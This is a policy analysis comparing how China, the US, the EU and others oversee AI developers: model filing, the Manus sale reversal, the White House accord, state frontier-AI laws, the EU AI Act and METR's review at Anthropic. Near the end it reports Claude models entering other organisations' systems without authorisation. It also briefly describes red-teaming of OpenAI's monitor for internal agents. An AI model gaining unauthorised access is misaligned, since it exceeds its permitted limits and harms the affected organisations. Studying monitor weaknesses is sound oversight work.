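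The Interim Measures refer most violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. For a start-up with paying customers, a suspension or a five-month delay could easily cost more than a fine.

### What the filing procedure misses

The Interim Measures exempt research and development that does not provide a service to the public, so a company can buy chips, train a model and learn what the model can do before having to file anything. It can also use the finished model internally without filing. That is sensible for a bank's office assistant, but the exemption also covers a developer that uses its strongest unreleased model to help build the next one.

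Most later versions also go unrecorded. Officials intended the filings for "deep synthesis" algorithms to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023. Regulators may hear about new versions privately, so they could know more than the public register shows.

The procedure has the least effect on open weights used abroad. Publishing weights on a foreign website does not appear to count as offering a service to the Chinese public, and Qian places overseas operations outside the registry. A company that downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot in Shanghai has to file, but no Chinese regulator reviews the service when Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. China's technology export controls might in principle apply to some releases, but Chinese developers have published weights regularly.

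### Rules on dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials have written about extreme risks from AI. On 9 September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China arranged the release of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee drew up with help from companies and researchers, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2025 edition discusses the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

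The standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654, has more practical force. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but regulators refer to it when they enforce the rules, so companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it. It asks developers to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have permission. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

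An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added the first mention of AI to China's Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a basis for future rules but does not itself specify which abilities developers should test for.

The rules are much more specific about speech than about dangerous abilities. A model must refuse 285 of 300 forbidden questions, but none of these documents sets a comparable pass mark for skill at cyberattacks or biological weapons, or requires a developer to stop training when a model reaches some level of danger. Some content tests may catch a model that explains how to make a bomb, but they don't measure what it can do once someone removes its safeguards.

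It is also unclear who would do the testing. China set up an AI Safety and Development Network as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Geopolitechs expected a planned international body, the WAIO, to replace the network as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, while the CAC remained in charge of domestic rules.

### Board seats and party organisations

Between 2020 and 2022 regulators stopped the share listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. State bodies also acquired board seats at some technology companies, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts, so the state can influence those companies from inside.

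Chinese officials often used golden shares, which are small holdings with special rights. In 2021, a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and chose one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary held licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese news and video services, which suggests that officials were more concerned about content than AI research. The closest known equivalent at a start-up that builds AI models is the national AI fund's vote at DeepSeek, but no published document gives that fund a director or a veto.

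Communist Party organisations are much more common than golden shares. Chinese company law requires companies to let Party members form one and to support its activities. In a private company the organisation has no vote on the board, but its members may include senior managers, and it gives officials a way to pass on requests and hear about problems. Almost any large Chinese company will have one, so its presence is weak evidence of who controls a particular developer.

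### Permission to take American money or travel

Officials can also act without publishing a rule. In April 2026 they told several private companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it, according to sources cited in Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. Regulators also decided that ByteDance, which had little need for new money, should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

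The government also discouraged foreign holding structures. Dismantling one, as StepFun did, can take months and lead to a large tax bill. The law firm Withers describes a wider push by the securities regulator for companies to list shares of a mainland company instead of an offshore parent. Listing this way makes foreign ownership easier for Chinese regulators to see and control.

A month later, on 26 May, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some founders, executives and researchers at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval to travel abroad. Some engineers had previously had to report their trips, but not necessarily to wait for permission. State companies have long held the passports of senior executives, but under the new restrictions officials choose people for their importance to AI, whatever their rank or employer.

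Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the agencies and companies did not comment. Nobody outside the government knows how many people need permission or how often officials refuse it. The policy is mainly a way to keep track of researchers if officials approve nearly every trip, but it could cut researchers off from colleagues and employers in the United States if officials refuse travel to conferences and job interviews there.

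### The Manus case

The sale of Manus to Meta shows how these powers work when a company tries to leave. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. It launched in March 2025 to so much excitement that people resold invitations. Manus ran on Western language models rather than its own, as Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Chinese commentators argued about whether it had made a technical breakthrough or just combined other companies' tools well.

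In April 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus's parent company at $500 million. The US Treasury began examining whether the deal broke American limits on investing in Chinese AI, and Senator John Cornyn publicly attacked it. By July, Manus had moved its China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. Crellin explains that the move got around both the American limits and Chinese rules on taking technology and capital abroad.

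On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Media reports put the price at $2 billion or more. Fortune (2025) reported that a Meta spokesperson promised Manus would have "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and would stop operating in China. This answered complaints in Washington but meant that China would lose the company completely.

The commerce ministry said in January that it would review Manus's sale to Meta under the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. The Financial Times reported, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, that officials were considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore.

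In March China's planning commission, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), summoned two of the founders to Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard added that they could still travel within the country. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter.

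On 27 April the NDRC published a one-sentence order prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw. The order gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". President Trump was due in Beijing a few weeks later, so the order may also have been useful in negotiations, but there is no evidence that this was its purpose.

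### The legal tool behind the order

The NDRC banned the purchase under China's security review of foreign investment, which has existed in its present form since 2021, rather than under the export controls that many lawyers had expected. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company.

A review can have three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last. They can approve a deal, attach conditions, forbid it or order the parties to undo a completed one. A buyer has "control" if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even with less than half the shares. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* explains that companies often consult officials while planning a deal and drop it if the answer sounds unfavourable.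 The number of published bans is therefore a poor measure of how many deals officials prevent.

The security review covers foreign investment in China, but Manus's parent company was in Singapore. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks regulators gave less weight to the company's address than to its Chinese founders, technology and data, and suggests they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. This is plausible, but the NDRC did not publish its reasoning. Perhaps the NDRC chose the security review because an export-control case would have required it to identify a restricted technology, which might have been awkward for an agent that ran on foreign models.

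### How Meta gave Manus back

Undoing the sale took about four months. In May, Manus's founders discussed raising about $1 billion from investors to buy the company back at a valuation of at least $2 billion, according to Reuters' *China’s Manus founders seek $1 billion to undo Meta takeover* (2026). By 11 June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Manus also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

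In August a group of Manus's former investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, bought the company from Meta for $2 billion. Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake to become the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). By early September Manus was again operating independently under its founders.

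If the aim was to punish American investors, the result is odd. Benchmark had invested in Manus at a valuation of $500 million, and Meta bought the company for about four times that. If Benchmark kept its proceeds, it made a large profit and avoided the risk of owning Manus afterwards. Meta got roughly its reported price back but lost months of work and whatever it had spent integrating the product. The founders lost the most freedom, though they recovered their company.

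The Chinese government also did this without owning Manus. It had power over the founders once they were in China, and Meta may have wanted to protect its large advertising sales to Chinese exporters. A founder with no family or business in China, selling to a company with no Chinese customers, might have been harder to stop.

### Closing the route through Singapore

An outbound investment regulation in force since 1 July 2026 makes a similar move riskier. It applies to individuals in China as well as companies, so it can cover a start-up's founders. Companies may not use an investment abroad to transfer restricted technology without a licence, and the ban includes indirect transfers, such as relocating engineers, giving technical guidance across borders or holding training abroad. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says some investors had treated these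 methods as a legal grey area.

Officials can also order an investor to sell assets after a deal is complete. But the regulation, published in June, left the details of the new security review to later rules, including which deals need review and how long it takes. Until those rules appear, founders have to guess, and many will probably ask officials informally before acting.

The levers serve different purposes, as the table shows.

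| Lever | What officials can do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model filing | Delay or refuse a public launch | Control of speech |
| Golden shares | Appoint a director or use a veto | Mostly control of speech |
| Capital approval | Keep out American investors | Protection of strategic assets |
| Travel approval | Keep leading researchers in the country | Protection of strategic assets |
| Deal review | Block or reverse a foreign purchase | Protection of strategic assets |
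| Safety framework | Recommend precautions | Limits on dangerous capabilities |

Only the last row is mainly about what a model could do in the wrong hands, and it is the only one that officials cannot enforce directly. Officials designed the others for different problems, but those measures could still help with safety. For example, a travel restriction could stop someone from taking knowledge of a dangerous model abroad, and a filing officer could delay a model that seemed too good at hacking.

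### What control costs founders and investors

A start-up's founders and investors usually take great risks because they hope to sell the company or list its shares. China's investigation of Manus's sale to Meta cast doubt on one popular way to cash out. Yang and Osawa report in *China’s Probe of Meta’s Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling* that the investigation led some Chinese start-ups to consider leaving China or moving some operations to Singapore. After China banned the sale, O’Melveny, an American law firm, advised clients to assume that any AI company with Chinese origins could remain within Beijing's reach, wherever it was based.

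This gives ambitious founders a reason to leave earlier, before they have technology that Beijing wants to keep. Bloomberg made the same point about engineers, who may decide earlier in their careers whether to stay or go abroad. Controls that keep today's leading researchers in China could therefore reduce the number who start their careers there. That effect would take years to appear, and strong domestic demand for AI engineers might outweigh it.

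Investors face a narrower market. American pension funds and university endowments supplied much of the venture capital that Chinese technology companies used for two decades. American limits on investing in Chinese AI, which took effect in January 2025, would have cut off part of that money anyway. Even without it, DeepSeek had more offers than it needed, but a less famous start-up may have to accept a lower valuation or more state funding.

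### Whether the state needs to own developers

One view is that private leadership leaves the state with a weaker understanding of technical risks than companies have. The best model builders work for companies, and regulators don't review a model until its developer has trained it. In 2023 the CAC had to soften its draft partly because companies and scholars explained why it would not work. State laboratories give officials some expertise, but these laboratories can test only the models they can obtain, and no published rule requires developers to hand over unreleased models.

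The opposing view is that the party-state has so much informal power that it does not need shares. Manus is strong evidence for this, because officials reversed the completed sale of a Singaporean company to an American one. The restrictions on travel and capital also support it. But in all of these cases officials were stopping something, and none shows them making a private developer build a particular model or choosing its research.

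The Manus case also does not show that officials notice problems early. Chinese media reported the company's move to Singapore in June 2025, but the government did not announce a review until January 2026, after Meta had bought the company. Officials could still undo the deal at that point, but they could not undo the release of a model's weights if someone later discovered that the model was good at attacking power grids.

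On this evidence, the Chinese state can stop a private developer from being sold to a foreign buyer much more reliably than it can judge what the developer's next model will be able to do. Buying more shares would not by itself improve that judgment, since a shareholder may know little about an experiment in progress. Requiring developers, whoever owns them, to report large training runs and let independent experts test models before release would help more.

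A history from the Carnegie Endowment suggests that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it needs growth. China now has strong models and a weak economy, so the pattern doesn't clearly predict what Beijing will do next. The controls of 2026 are consistent with tightening from technological strength, but officials may relax them if founders leave or private investors stop investing.

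## What other governments can require of AI developers

Chinese officials barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country and published no reason. American and European officials usually need a law or a contract to get information from AI companies or stop their activities, and companies can challenge the officials in court, as Anthropic did with partial success against the Pentagon.

### The White House Accord

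The broadest federal arrangement in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole system. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

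The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

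Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter accreditation, but good evidence supports the concern. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The White House could copy that design without owning any part of an AI company.

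The federal government also tests some models itself. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but the administration had not published the framework by September. That month, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the framework secret may stop developers from training their models to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reviews are demanding.

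### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws that share most of their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and place the heaviest duties on those that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. By the estimates given earlier, training Grok 4 took about five times the computing threshold, and training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of it. An efficient developer can therefore build a strong model without coming under these laws.

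Illinois requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company recognises a model that could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk and how it protects unreleased weights, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, whereas China's filing rules exempt internal use. Developers must publish another report when they release a new frontier model.

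| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

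Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois and New York laws. In California, employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can also sue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Such lawsuits could matter more than the fines. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, and a company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. None of the three laws lets officials block a release.

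The Illinois audit is the strictest of these requirements. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, and must get all the materials it needs, according to DLA Piper (2026). But the auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework it wrote, so an audit can catch violations of the framework more easily than weaknesses in it. The developer also still hires the auditor, as under the accord. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would partly address Desai's question by having the government license and oversee auditing organisations.

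### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers that put a new model on the EU market have had to document how it works, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most open-source developers can skip the documentation but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

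The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, but V3 and Switzerland's Apertus still fall below it. The Commission can also apply these rules to a smaller model that it judges comparably powerful. Most leading American developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

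Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start using its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the duties had taken effect. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model with the help of outside experts and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $47 billion in revenue could be fined up to about $1.4 billion, or 470 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois.

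Four months is too short to tell how firmly the Commission will act. Ownership aside, it also has reason to hesitate because withdrawing a leading American model would leave European companies and public bodies with few equally good alternatives.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

A developer can satisfy a duty to report with a document that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much more outsiders can learn when they have access to a company. From August to October, staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews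 and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large. Benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The access mattered most because it let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report with a private version. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator and judged that the public report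 had understated the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

A rate of 1.97 is below 2, so Anthropic's public statement was defensible. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the company had written down a doubt that it left out of the public version, so an outside reader could not have known about it.

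Even with this access, METR could publish only part of what it found. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

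The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report and drew only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing, perhaps because the reviewers had seen fewer secrets. A regulator with a legal right to see the unredacted evidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

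METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, a worry that a government inspector with a legal right of entry would not have.

### Does public ownership improve oversight?

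The Saudi government owns the AI developer HUMAIN, so it doesn't have to negotiate for access. It can demand internal documents, replace managers and cancel training runs, and the company can't withhold information from it as a trade secret. This gives it an advantage over an American attorney general, who can mostly just fine a company after the fact. But these powers help only if the government employs people who understand the models and wants to hear bad news.

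Governments are often lenient towards public bodies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. A city water utility is very different from an AI developer, but it at least answers to a regulator from another level of government, whereas Abu Dhabi's government would be supervising its own research institute.

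The United States had a similar conflict of interest with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and critics thought it neglected safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and made a separate agency responsible for safety regulation. A state that owns an AI developer could also create a separate safety regulator, but the regulator would need its own budget, its own experts and the legal power to overrule the ministry that owns the company.

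| | Private developer under law | State-owned developer | Open public laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Whatever the law or a contract requires, often with redactions | Complete for the owner, but perhaps very little for the public | Released weights, data and methods are open to everyone |
| Power to halt | None under the three American state laws, but the EU can seek withdrawal | The owner can stop work at once | The funder can stop the next model, but nobody can recall downloaded weights |
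| Independence of the overseer | Good if the regulator has no stake, weaker if the developer picks its auditor | Poor unless a separate body is in charge | Good, but nobody may have the job of checking |
| Main conflict of interest | The auditor wants to keep its client | The state wants its investment to succeed | The laboratory wants its grant renewed |

An open laboratory gives outsiders the most access. They needed no contract to assess the public summary of Apertus's training data, and they can publish whatever they find. Openness is less risky for Apertus because the model is far from the frontier. It would be much harder to defend for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

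### When the state pays or depends

A government can have a conflict of interest without owning a developer. France's state investment bank put money into Mistral in June 2023. That November, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The state's stake was small and probably didn't determine France's position. France also wanted European competitors to the American companies, and Italy took the same position without a comparable company. Still, France was arguing for weaker rules on a national champion it was promoting. The EU adopted binding rules despite the three countries' opposition.

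South Korea's science ministry has a more direct conflict of interest, because it pays the developers in the national model contest and also enforces the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. New rules often come with a grace period, so this is weak evidence of favouritism. The conflict would grow if the state bought shares in a frontier developer in 2027, because a strict ruling could then reduce the value of the state's investment.

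In the United States, the government is mainly a customer of AI developers. Stan reports that Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude, while the task force is supposed to encourage better controls. One official can pursue both aims, but a developer that depends on military contracts may hesitate to tell him that a model isn't ready.

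### Evidence that would settle the question

Counts of incidents are easy to misread. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. A state-owned developer that reported none might have safer models, weaker models or a reason not to disclose incidents. A more useful figure would be the number of incidents an overseer discovered before the developer reported them.

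Planted faults would allow a fairer comparison, because the testers would know what the overseer should find. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did something similar at OpenAI. In a three-week exercise, they found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Repeating the exercise at HUMAIN or a Korean developer would help show whether state backing makes a difference.

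Delayed releases would also be good evidence if the overseer recorded its reasons before anyone knew how the model would perform. Otherwise, it is hard to tell a delay for safety from one caused by a chip shortage. Researchers should also count the models that an overseer allowed and later had to restrict.

Anthropic's compliance with the Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on foreign access is one clear case of a private developer obeying a government order, though the government used export controls rather than a safety law. A state-owned developer obeying its owner would prove little. A better test would be whether a regulator could delay a model that the ministry funding it wanted to release. If the ministry could overrule the regulator, the state would have the power to halt the model but no independent oversight of it.
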